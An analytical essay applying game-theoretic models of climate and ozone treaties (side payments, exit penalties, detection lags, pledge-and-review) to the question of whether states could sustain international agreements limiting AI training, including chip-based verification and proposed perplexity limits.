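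In all five models, a climate coalition of rich countries would not hold without payments, but the models differ on which countries would leave. The United States stays in two and leaves in three, mainly because the models make different assumptions about where climate damage falls. They differ even though climate economists had been estimating that damage for decades. Nobody has comparable estimates for AI, so a forecaster's calculation of which states need paying would mostly reflect the forecaster's own assumptions about stakes.

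### Making it costly to leave

Members can also hold a coalition together by making it costly to leave. Grabisch and colleagues modelled four countries, three of them vulnerable to pollution and one not. Countries join or leave one at a time, and are more likely to make a move the more they would gain from it. Without a cost of leaving, the process always ended with a coalition of two vulnerable countries.

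A departing country might instead lose money or reputation. Once that loss reached 1.424, the coalition of all four became stable. The invulnerable country determines this threshold because it gets 4.5 outside the coalition and 3.076 inside, so the penalty has to be worth nearly a third of what it gets outside.

Even then, the four-country coalition forms only if the invulnerable country moves first, which happens about 19% of the time. Otherwise two vulnerable countries pair up and no other country wants to join them, because an exit cost keeps members in but gives outsiders no reason to enter. The 19% shouldn't be taken literally, because it comes from the model's rule that a country's chance of going first is proportional to what it earns alone.

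Combining exit penalties with side payments works better than using either alone. By Grabisch and colleagues' figures, the four countries together get 27.8, but their outside options add up to 29.0, so payments alone cannot keep them all in the agreement. An exit penalty of about 0.3 per country lowers the outside options enough for payments to work. That is about a fifth of the penalty needed without payments.

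Their figures also show that a country with nothing at stake can be easier to keep in a coalition than one with a lot at stake. Payments can keep the invulnerable country in a coalition with the two vulnerable countries that have the largest economies, because the three get 23.4 in total and their outside options sum to 23.2. Payments cannot keep the three vulnerable countries together, since their total of 21.7 is less than the 22.2 they would get from their outside options. The invulnerable country gets 4.5 outside whatever the others do, whereas a vulnerable country gets more outside a larger coalition.

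### Pushers, draggers and the states in between

Few forecasters will have payoff numbers for every state. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, describe a simpler method that requires judging only how vulnerable each country is to the problem and how much it would cost that country to act. They expect pushers, which have high vulnerability and low costs, to demand strict rules, and draggers, which have low vulnerability and high costs, to resist them. Bystanders are low on both measures. Intermediates are high on both, so they want the problem solved but find action expensive.

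The method has a mixed record. It predicted most countries' positions on the ozone layer. For acid rain in Europe, it explained the pushers' behavior, but countries in the other three groups mostly did little. Ian Rowlands applied it to climate policy and found that 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted. He sorted countries into three kinds of response, so random guessing would get about eight right on average, and 11 or more about one time in seven. Yasuko Kawashima's interviews on climate policy in five rich countries showed one reason for the misses, which was that political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had pushed for cuts regardless of the costs or the scientific evidence.

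Applied to AI, the method classifies the United States and China as intermediates and nearly every other country as pushers. But Sprinz and Vaahtoranta warn that their categories become less reliable when countries hardly differ, and countries hardly differ in their exposure to AI. The prediction also fits badly with French and German lobbying over the EU AI Act. Perceptions can change quickly, though. West Germany reversed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s after Germans learned how badly it had damaged their own forests. A serious AI accident could similarly change the position of a government that had been stalling on an agreement.

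Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also expect some draggers to sign agreements to extract resources from the other members or to influence later negotiations, and then to comply very little. Pushers may comply even if they stay out. A side payment can therefore secure signatures from the states least likely to comply.

### Why states find it hard to pay each other

The calculations so far assume that everyone knows every state's outside option. In practice a government knows its own and has reason to exaggerate it. In the two-state example, the high-stake state would pay up to 15.5. Suppose it thinks the other state is equally likely to accept 7 or, perhaps because of opposition at home, to need 14. Offering 14 always works and leaves the high-stake state 1.5 better off than acting alone. Offering 7 works half the time and leaves it 8.5 better off when it does, for an average gain of 4.25. So it offers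 7, and half the time the talks fail even though a deal that would have helped both was available.

If governments paid others to close large training programmes, a government without one might start one so that it could be paid to close it.

States that pay others to join also have trouble committing to stay themselves. In the ten-state example with identical states, a fourth member would lose 1.5 by joining, while the existing three would gain 2.5 each, so they could easily pay it to join. But once it had joined, each of the original three could get 15.5 by leaving, more than by staying and paying. The payment works only if the three have already bound themselves to stay, the kind of commitment Carraro and Siniscalco's result required.

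The timing of payments creates a similar problem. A state paid in advance can take the money and break its promise, while a state paid only after an inspection has to trust the payer. In the two-state example, a state that joined and then secretly cut its restraint back to 1 unit would save 8, so a payment on inspection must be at least 8, not 7. If the two agree on 10 a year, a payer that withheld the money would keep 10 once, but cooperation would end and it would lose 5.5 in every later year. It will pay if it values next year's payoff at about 65% or more of this year's, which most governments probably do, though an administration about to leave office may not. Weikard and Dellink (2008), in *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations*, found that when agreements can be renegotiated, the payment rule that best stabilises a one-off agreement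 may no longer be the best one.

Side payments are also politically difficult because voters can easily see a payment to another government in the budget, but not the restraint it buys. In the United States, Congress has to appropriate the money, and few members would support a fund that paid China to slow down its AI industry. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta suggest that transfers work best when they are small relative to the donor's wealth and large relative to the recipient's. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer, fits that description, but a payment from the United States to China could not.

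Governments that don't want to send money can offer technology, but they cannot easily take it back. A donor can stop the next instalment of a grant. With technology, it loses its leverage once the recipient's engineers know how to build something, because the recipient can then leave the agreement and keep what it learned.

### What could serve as payment in an AI agreement

Access to AI is the obvious side payment, since developing countries and middle powers both want it. The forms of access differ in whether the provider can withdraw them. A provider can switch off cloud access within minutes. Delivered chips stay with the recipient, although it will want the next generation within a few years. Model weights are a file, so a government that has copied them can keep them permanently.

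In the models above, a payment costs the giver exactly what it is worth to the recipient. Giving a foreign health ministry cloud access to an existing AI model may cost the provider much less than the ministry gains. If the high-stake state could deliver 45 worth of benefits for half that, it could keep the three partners that the table shows it cannot afford.

Access to AI models counts as a side payment only if a state could not get it without joining the agreement. American firms already sell their models in most countries, so an agreement would have to offer something extra, such as guaranteed supply, lower prices or models that are not on general sale.

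Chips pose a different problem as a side payment. A limit on training would restrict access to them, so paying a state in chips to accept the limit gives it more capacity to break it. States that help others with civilian nuclear power face the same difficulty. Medical AI raises this problem less. A system that reads X-rays or screens for tuberculosis is valuable to a country with few doctors and of little use for building a frontier model. Systems that design drugs need more care, since some of the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon.

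The United States and China could both afford to compensate countries that host data centres or lose chip sales. The United States could offer China tariff relief more easily than money or chips, because tariff relief needs no appropriation from Congress, does not directly add to China's compute, and lets Washington restore the tariffs if China breaks the agreement. Easing chip export controls would be worth more to China, but it would narrow the American lead.

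Payments from the exposed majority to the states with the capability would be the hardest to arrange. Suppose ten states each have a stake of 1, but only one of them, the leader, has any AI to restrain. Acting alone, the leader exercises 1 unit of restraint. The best outcome for the ten together would be 10 units, and the other nine could compensate the leader by paying 4.5 each. Each of them would then gain 5.5 instead of 1. But a state that refused to pay would get 9 for nothing as long as the other eight kept paying. The same reasoning applied to smaller groups leaves only two of the nine paying. The leader would then exercise 3 units, and the coalition would again have three members.

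## How restraint in AI differs from cutting pollution

The free-riding model fits the roughly 190 governments with little compute, because they benefit from restraint in two countries and can offer little of their own.

The model fits those two countries much less well. A government that breaks a climate treaty saves some money on energy, and every other member suffers slightly more warming. A government that breaks a limit on AI training might end up with systems its rivals cannot match, and the more faithfully the rivals kept to the limit, the further behind they would be. Arms-control specialists use the term "breakout" for a secret or sudden violation of this kind, meant to win a lasting lead before others can respond.

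The United States and China could avoid the three-member limit by agreeing between themselves, but they would have to trust each other.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two countries each choose whether to hold back or race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In an assurance game, each prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will too, and otherwise prefers to race.

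*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, shows how beliefs about catastrophe change which of the two games countries are playing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. In the model, two identical countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. One country develops AGI first and gets a benefit, A, while the other gets a smaller benefit, B, from adopting it later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, x, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

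The table shows each country's expected payoff when A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%.

| | Risk cost of 1 | Risk cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 7 | 5 |
| Both race | 5 | 3 |
| It holds back, its rival races | 3 | 1 |

With a risk cost of 1, a country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (7 instead of 6) or races (5 instead of 3). Both countries therefore race and get 5, though each would get 6 if both held back. With a risk cost of 3, a country whose rival holds back gets 6 by also holding back and 5 by racing, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is stable too, because a country that stopped while its rival continued would drop from 3 to 1.

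The game changes when the risk cost exceeds what a country gains by racing alone, which is (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 2 in this example. A country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is greater than this gain divided by the risk cost. That threshold is two-thirds with a risk cost of 3 and a quarter with a risk cost of 8. If the risk cost is below 2, the threshold is greater than one, so even certainty that the rival will hold back is not enough.

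In the model, racing is the best reply to a racing rival however high the risk cost, because one racer creates the whole risk and a second adds nothing to it. Abraham and colleagues list that assumption among those that others might change. If a second racer doubled the cost in the right-hand column, a country facing a racing rival would get 0 by racing and 1 by holding back, so it would hold back.

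They also assume that both governments see the same risk. If Washington put the cost at 3 and Beijing at 1, Beijing would race regardless, and Washington, expecting that, would race too, so the less worried government decides the outcome. Karl Mueller makes a related point in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), arguing that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

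Two other contributors to that collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, disagree about the dangers of a faster race. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments can only guess at each other's capabilities, and that a faster, more open race might be steadier. Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger because competitors cut corners on safety. In the RAND model, Kreps's argument is about how sure each side can be of the other, and Brundage's is about the size of the risk cost. Both could be right, in which case a faster race would make restraint more valuable and easier to trust. But Kreps's argument depends on competitors sharing information while they race, which they seldom do.

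### How long cheating can go unnoticed

The countries in the table choose once. Over repeated rounds, a cheat usually keeps its advantage only until its rival notices.

Let R be what a country gets each month while both hold back, T what it gets while it cheats and its rival still holds back, and P what each gets after the agreement collapses, with T greater than R and R greater than P. The monthly discount factor, d, is the value of a payoff next month relative to the same payoff now. If the rival discovers the cheating after L months and abandons the agreement for good, a country's total payoffs are:

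- from holding back: R/(1 − d)
- from cheating: [T(1 − d^L) + P·d^L]/(1 − d)

Holding back is at least as good if R ≥ T − (T − P)d^L. Rearranging gives the condition for restraint:

d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the ten-state example of secret cheating, L is one round. The table shows the longest lag at which cheating is still deterred when R is 3 and P is 1.

| Cheating payoff, T | Longest lag if d = 0.95 | Longest lag if d = 0.99 |
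|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.5 months | 69 months |
| 10 | 4.9 months | 25 months |
| 20 | 2.2 months | 11 months |

A discount factor of 0.95 a month implies quite a lot of impatience, since it makes a payoff a year away worth 54% of the same payoff today. But a 5% chance each month that the agreement will collapse for an unrelated reason has the same effect. The American and Chinese commitments on AI are only political, so the middle column probably describes them better than the right-hand one.

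In the calculation, a state that cheats goes back to the collapse payoff of 1 as soon as its rival finds out. If a successful breakout instead gave it 8 a month forever, more than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint, cheating would be the better choice however quickly the rival noticed, because the rival would have no punishment left that could take the lead away. Patience normally helps cooperation, but here it makes the temptation to cheat stronger, because a patient government cares more about the years in which it would be ahead.

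Even a modest chance of a lasting lead makes cheating much harder to deter. With T at 5 and d at 0.95, a 10% chance of winning 8 a month cuts the longest tolerable lag from 13.5 months to 9.8, and a 20% chance cuts it to 5.1. At 29% or more, no lag is short enough to deter cheating. Slow detection would give a cheat more time to benefit and presumably a better chance of winning.

Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result by treating AGI as a one-time event that ends the game. In their repeated version, AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability, and until then the countries collect smaller returns from ordinary progress. Both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. The risk cost of 1 from the first table gives a prisoner's dilemma. If the returns per round are 1 each while both hold back, 2 for a country racing alone and 0 each while both race, then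 by their formula the deal holds only if the chance that AGI arrives in any given round is below one half. If that chance instead rises as the technology matures, as seems likely, restraint will be hardest to sustain just before AGI arrives.

It is also uncertain whether any state could win a permanent lead. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, argues that AGI would not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, because nobody could test a disarming first strike in advance and the defender could respond with decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. On this view, even a state with an enormous economic and military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. That makes a breakout less valuable against the United States or China, but it would not protect a country without nuclear weapons. A leader who did not accept Fearon's argument would still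 be tempted to try for a permanent lead.

### An agreement built into the chips

In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) asked under what conditions two major powers would keep an agreement enforced through AI chips. In this scheme, a tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed or stop it from breaking agreed rules.

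In one paper's model of an AI agreement, continued cooperation is worth 1 to each side. If one side cheats, the agreement collapses and both race. Winning the race is worth 1.5, losing is worth 0, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. The 10% is based partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, raised to allow for a world without coordination. The expected value of cheating is therefore 1.35 (1.5 × 0.9) times the cheater's probability of winning the race, which exceeds the value of cooperating only if that probability is above 74%. According to the paper, chip-based verification could plausibly reveal violations too quickly for a cheater to get such good odds.

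The result depends heavily on how much governments want to win. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%, barely better than the even odds a cheat would have with no head start. If governments also put the risk of catastrophe at a third, the threshold rises back to 75%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that counting defeat by a rival as no better than human extinction is unrealistic. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, and winning is again worth 1.5, the threshold drops from 74% to about 68%.

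An AI agreement could rely on chips that only report what they are doing or on chips that block forbidden work. Chips that only report would leave each country with a large stock of unrestricted computing power, which it could turn to forbidden work the day the agreement failed. The race that followed would be sudden, though fear of it might help hold the agreement together. Chips that block forbidden work avoid this problem, but a country that found a flaw in the restriction could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

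### Leaders, laggards and a freeze

Abraham and colleagues model identical countries, as do Aarne and Petrie once the agreement is running. But a country deciding whether to join may already be well ahead or well behind. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a leader with an 80% chance of winning can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the 1 it would get from an equal agreement. It should refuse unless it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. The laggard can expect only 0.27 from racing, so it should be eager to sign.

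The laggard, though the weaker party, could offer the leader a side payment in the form of concessions, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. The laggard gains 0.73 from an agreement and the leader needs only 0.08, so there is plenty of room for a bargain, perhaps one that allots the leader more compute. But the leader would worry that the laggard could take the concessions back once the leader had given up its lead.

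The form of the limit matters as much as the size of the concession. A freeze that holds every country at its present compute keeps the leader in front, so leaders should prefer it. Laggards should prefer a common ceiling on the size of training runs, because it stops the leader first and lets them catch up until they reach the same ceiling.

Whether a state prefers a freeze to a race depends on how it expects the gap with its rival to change. A leader that expects its rival to catch up gains from stopping now, and so does a laggard that expects to fall further behind. A freeze is easiest to agree when both are pessimistic, even though they cannot both be right, and nearly impossible when both are optimistic. The American share of compute has been rising, so on compute alone China has more to gain from a freeze than the United States, unless Beijing expects its chip industry to catch up.

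An agreement that calls only for caution, without stopping anyone, can reverse the problem. With the RAND prizes of 10 and 2, suppose the leader has an 80% chance of being first if both sides are careful. Racing alone might raise the leader's chance to 90%, an expected gain of 0.8, while the laggard might double its chance from 20% to 40% by racing alone, an expected gain of 1.6. If the risk from racing counts as a loss of 1, the leader would hold back only if it were sure the laggard would too, but the laggard would race anyway, so the leader would race as well. A forecaster needs to know how an agreement would affect the existing lead before guessing which side will resist it.

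### What inspectors could check

Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and large data centres, with inspectors watching production and tracking the chips to their owners. They also suggest testing a random sample, perhaps one device in a thousand, to catch tampered chips. The sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one chip from a tampered batch of 1,000, and a 99% chance for a batch of 5,000, so it would almost certainly expose anyone trying to build a large cluster from tampered chips.

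Sampling at the factory does not account for chips that disappear afterwards or that countries already own. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China through 2025 could match six clusters of 100,000 H100s. Anyone setting up a registry now would have to find them. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to do much of this work, as they already do for nuclear weapons.

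Counting chips does not show how they are used. The same chips can train a frontier model or answer customers' questions, so checking the scale of a training run requires records from inside the data centre. The proposed on-chip processor could supply them, but each side would have to trust that the other had not built a back door into it. One remedy is to pass everything through two processors, one from each bloc, which Aarne and Petrie guess might raise the security overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

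Inspectors on site could check the records against the equipment, if governments let them in. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection edited for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, argue that AI falls in an arms-control "dead zone". Nuclear programmes have distinctive facilities that outsiders can watch, but civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to see both commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that states and companies mark military systems, for instance by using separate hardware, so that outsiders could distinguish them from civilian ones.

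If some inspections are random and cheating has a fixed chance h of being discovered each month, restraint holds when h is at least (1 − d)(T − R)/[d(R − P)]. With the earlier figures and d at 0.95, h must be at least 5% for a cheating payoff of 5 and 18% for a payoff of 10. The formula assumes that the benefits of cheating stop on discovery, but a cheat could keep a finished model. The run on 100,000 H100s described earlier takes only 100 days, and at an 18% monthly chance of discovery, about half of such runs would finish undetected. Inspections therefore have to be frequent enough to interrupt training, which is a much tougher standard than the formula implies.

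### Disputes over what to measure

Even with perfect inspections, members would still argue over what to limit. A fixed limit on compute allows more capable AI as methods improve, and falling prices suggest how quickly. Roodman's report for Epoch AI, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a hard science exam. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen six times faster than the price of compute, so cheaper chips can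 explain only a small part of the fall.

*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports a fall in the cost of running AI models, and the cost of training them may fall at a different rate. The trend still matters for verification. If prices fell in proportion to the chip time needed and the trend continued, 10,000 hidden chips could do next year what would take 130,000 today, so inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller sites.

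If training methods became three times as efficient each year for two years, a cap of 10^26 operations would then allow a model that would need 9 × 10^26 today. Aarne and Petrie conclude that members would have to monitor their thresholds and renegotiate them. Each renegotiation would give a dissatisfied member another chance to refuse.

In November 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, suggested measuring the models themselves. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure of the next token (a word or piece of a word) as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example by finding a successor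 to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on laboratories to limit how far AI may exceed people (*People must remain in control of the future*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they proposed no level for the first limit, no body to check it and no penalty for crossing it. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", which is the usual complaint of a party that holds back alone.

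The proposal has an advantage over a compute cap, because better training methods lower perplexity and so count towards the limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, who welcomed the proposal. One of them thought it much better than compute alone for this reason.

The measure's main weakness is that it covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, to teach it to reason and carry out tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for OpenAI's rival Anthropic on 4 December. The paper published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but noted that the measure omits reinforcement learning. Anthropic also warns that a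 limit on pretraining would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning and leave them time to find better ways to train models.

A limit on pretraining that leaves out reinforcement learning can miss large gains in capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have let through nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Capabilities grew almost twice as fast in that period as before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, so the limit would catch more now.

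Scores from different laboratories are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 800 units. If the first divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,250, they score 0.80 and 0.64 per token. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 on this logarithmic scale, so a per-token limit there would stop the second model and let the first continue. Scoring by the character would solve this, but the laboratories would still need to agree on a common test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

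Governments also can't observe perplexity from outside. An inspector would have to run the model on the secret text before reinforcement learning changed the model, and be sure that it was the developer's best. This would require close to the access to weights and training that Chatham House thinks China cannot accept. Inspectors could use compute as a rough check on reported scores. If a country with a million chips reported no model better than those its rivals had trained on a hundred thousand, inspectors would have good reason to ask for a visit, though not proof of cheating, since most of the chips might be serving customers.

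## Payments, penalties and pledges in the ozone and climate treaties

Damage to the ozone layer or the climate affects every country, so the free-riding model should apply to treaties on both. Yet members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, while greenhouse gas emissions are higher than when the first climate treaty was signed in 1992.

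### Why the United States would have acted alone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled most refrigerators and propelled most spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift upwards and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone shields people from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The United States, which then accounted for nearly half of world CFC use, banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before any treaty limited CFCs.

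The law professor Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes the later American enthusiasm for a treaty to the government's own estimates. The table gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | United States cuts alone | All states follow the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
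| Net benefit | 1,352 | 3,554 |

The benefit estimates depend on forecasts of cancers as far ahead as 2165 and on a low discount rate, so the exact totals are unreliable. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits sixtyfold, they would still have exceeded the costs of acting alone, so the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

The United States still needed other countries to cut their CFC use. The EPA expected 15.7% of the ozone layer to be gone by 2050 without controls, 10.4% if only the United States acted and 1.9% under the Montreal Protocol. Its estimates for 2100 were 50%, 49% and 1.2%. American cuts alone would only have delayed the damage, because CFC use was growing elsewhere. Nearly every state joined the treaty and it achieved a great deal, which is hard to reconcile with Barrett's result that most states sign mainly when full cooperation is barely better than none.

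Industry support helped the ozone negotiations. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, fought regulation until 1986, when American firms were making progress on substitutes, and then backed international controls. A worldwide limit would create a worldwide market for the substitutes and stop rivals from moving production to states outside the treaty. The British government resisted controls to protect its own producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. The United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95% and the European Community wanted a freeze, and they settled on a 50% cut by 1998.

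### The trade ban and the fund

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and provided for later bans on importing products that contained them. A non-member that could show it obeyed the protocol's limits was exempt. Economists have since proposed similar penalties for "climate clubs".

A trade ban can deter free-riding, but only once the coalition is large. Suppose that in the ten-state example members refuse to trade with outsiders, and each side loses 4 points for every broken trading relationship. A state that left the full coalition would lose nine partners, or 36 points, and end up with 45.5 instead of the 50 it gets by staying. But if only three states had joined, a fourth would lose six partners by joining and three by staying out, leaving it with −10 inside and 3.5 outside. In this example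 a state gains by joining only when more than six others are already members.

To address this problem, the protocol's drafters required at least 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption before the treaty could enter into force, so the ban could not begin until the treaty covered most of the market. It took effect in January 1989. By June 1990 its 60 or so members accounted for over 90% of production and consumption, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990).

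China and India had still not joined the Montreal Protocol. They used few CFCs but expected to need many more as their people bought refrigerators. The protocol already allowed developing countries to increase their use, up to a ceiling, for ten years before halving it over the next ten, but India's delegate said that the original text discriminated against them.

At that June 1990 meeting, in London, the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. Negotiators had estimated that the existing members would need about $120 million for equipment and other capital spending in the first three years, and that India, China, Brazil and others would add $100–120 million, according to UNEP. The members settled on $160 million, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined. Margaret Thatcher likewise promised at least $9 million from Britain,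 rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. These conditions meant that donors did not have to pay the extra money before other countries joined.

The Indian and Chinese delegates left London saying they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. China joined in June 1991. India joined on 19 June 1992, according to Chronicle India's *Ratification of Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol*. By December 1992, a British minister was putting the treaty's fund at $240 million (Hansard 1992).

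The fund has remained small. The Multilateral Fund's three-year budgets from 1991 to 2026 add up to $6.2 billion, or about $173 million a year from all donors together. By the EPA's figures, the United States alone gained $2.2 trillion from having the rest of the world follow the protocol. Figures in the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* imply that it has spent an average of about $425,000 on each of more than 10,000 projects in 144 countries. Donors could see what their money bought, which was often a change of equipment at a particular factory.

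Members still fight over the fund's budget every three years. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027–29, including $335 million left over from earlier years. Expert estimates of the need ran from $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that the United States had complained a year earlier that the previous budget of $965 million was too high and that the fund would probably approve little more than half of it. The size of the leftover suggests that the complaint had some basis.

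### What deserves the credit

The Montreal Protocol had strong American self-interest, a trade ban, a fund and good substitutes behind it, and their effects cannot be cleanly separated in a single case. Sunstein gives most weight to self-interest. He cites work by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler showing that many countries cut CFCs before the protocol took effect and by more than it required. States would therefore have made some of the cuts credited to the treaty anyway.

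Self-interest cannot explain why China and India joined, though. They stayed out until the fund was created and joined within two years, so the fund is the best-supported explanation. The fund also fits the theory that side payments work best when one side cares a great deal and the other hardly at all. Sunstein suggests that countries with mostly dark-skinned populations had less to gain, because skin cancer risk falls mainly on light-skinned people.

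The trade ban's effect has the least direct evidence behind it. Almost every state joined, so members seldom had to impose the ban, and nobody can observe how many states would have stayed out without it. In his comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, Barrett puts more weight than Sunstein does on enforcement and on the danger of polluting industries moving abroad. DuPont's warning about non-signatory states supports his view.

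These measures were affordable because firms found other ways to keep food cold. If the substitutes had cost a hundred times as much, then by the EPA's estimates acting alone would have cost the United States more than it gained, and the fund would have been far too small.

### Kyoto and Copenhagen

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change set no limits on emissions, largely because the United States resisted them. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, by 2008–12, but required nothing of developing countries, including China and India. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any treaty of that kind, and President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001. Sunstein explains that prominent analyses at the time suggested the United States would pay far more than it gained even if every party complied.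 Daniel Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change. He may be right about the method, but what matters for forecasting is that American officials believed the treaty was a bad deal.

To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 states, including enough industrialised states to account for at least 55% of all industrialised states' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36% and Russia 17%, so once the United States refused to ratify, a reluctant Russia could block the treaty by itself. Russia ratified in 2004, after securing European support for its entry into the World Trade Organization. Complying was easy because Russia had promised only to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and they had collapsed along with Soviet industry.

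Members of the Kyoto Protocol that missed their targets were supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, warned that the agreement might not deliver the cuts it promised. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2010 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 it announced its withdrawal, which took effect a year later and freed it from having to make up the shortfall. A penalty that applies only to members gives a failing member a reason to leave, whereas Montreal's trade ban applied to non-members.

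Leaders met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol and failed, as some forecasters had predicted. Rich countries would not accept another treaty that did not limit China's emissions, and China and India would not accept binding limits. On the last night, the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted an accord under which each country would write its own pledge. Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan, Tuvalu and a few others objected. Adoption required consensus, so the conference could only "take note" of the text.

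### Paris and the gap between pledges and goals

The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept Copenhagen's design but was much better prepared. A year earlier, the United States and China had announced their targets together, which made it harder for others to refuse. Every member must submit a pledge every five years, and each pledge is supposed to be stronger than the last, but members need not meet their pledges. Just before the agreement was adopted, negotiators changed "shall" to "should" in the sentence on rich countries' cuts, which let President Obama join without Senate approval.

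Nearly every state joined the Paris Agreement. The Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* attributes this to members' freedom to set their own targets, and notes that the same freedom lets them promise little. Members also hesitate to criticise each other for missing targets that they may miss themselves.

UNEP's October 2026 assessment, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), compares the new pledges with the cuts needed to return warming to 1.5°C by 2100 after a peak of 1.7–1.8°C. All figures are changes from 2025 emissions of 58.4 billion tonnes.

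| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts if countries fully carry out their new pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Cuts needed | 18% | 45% |

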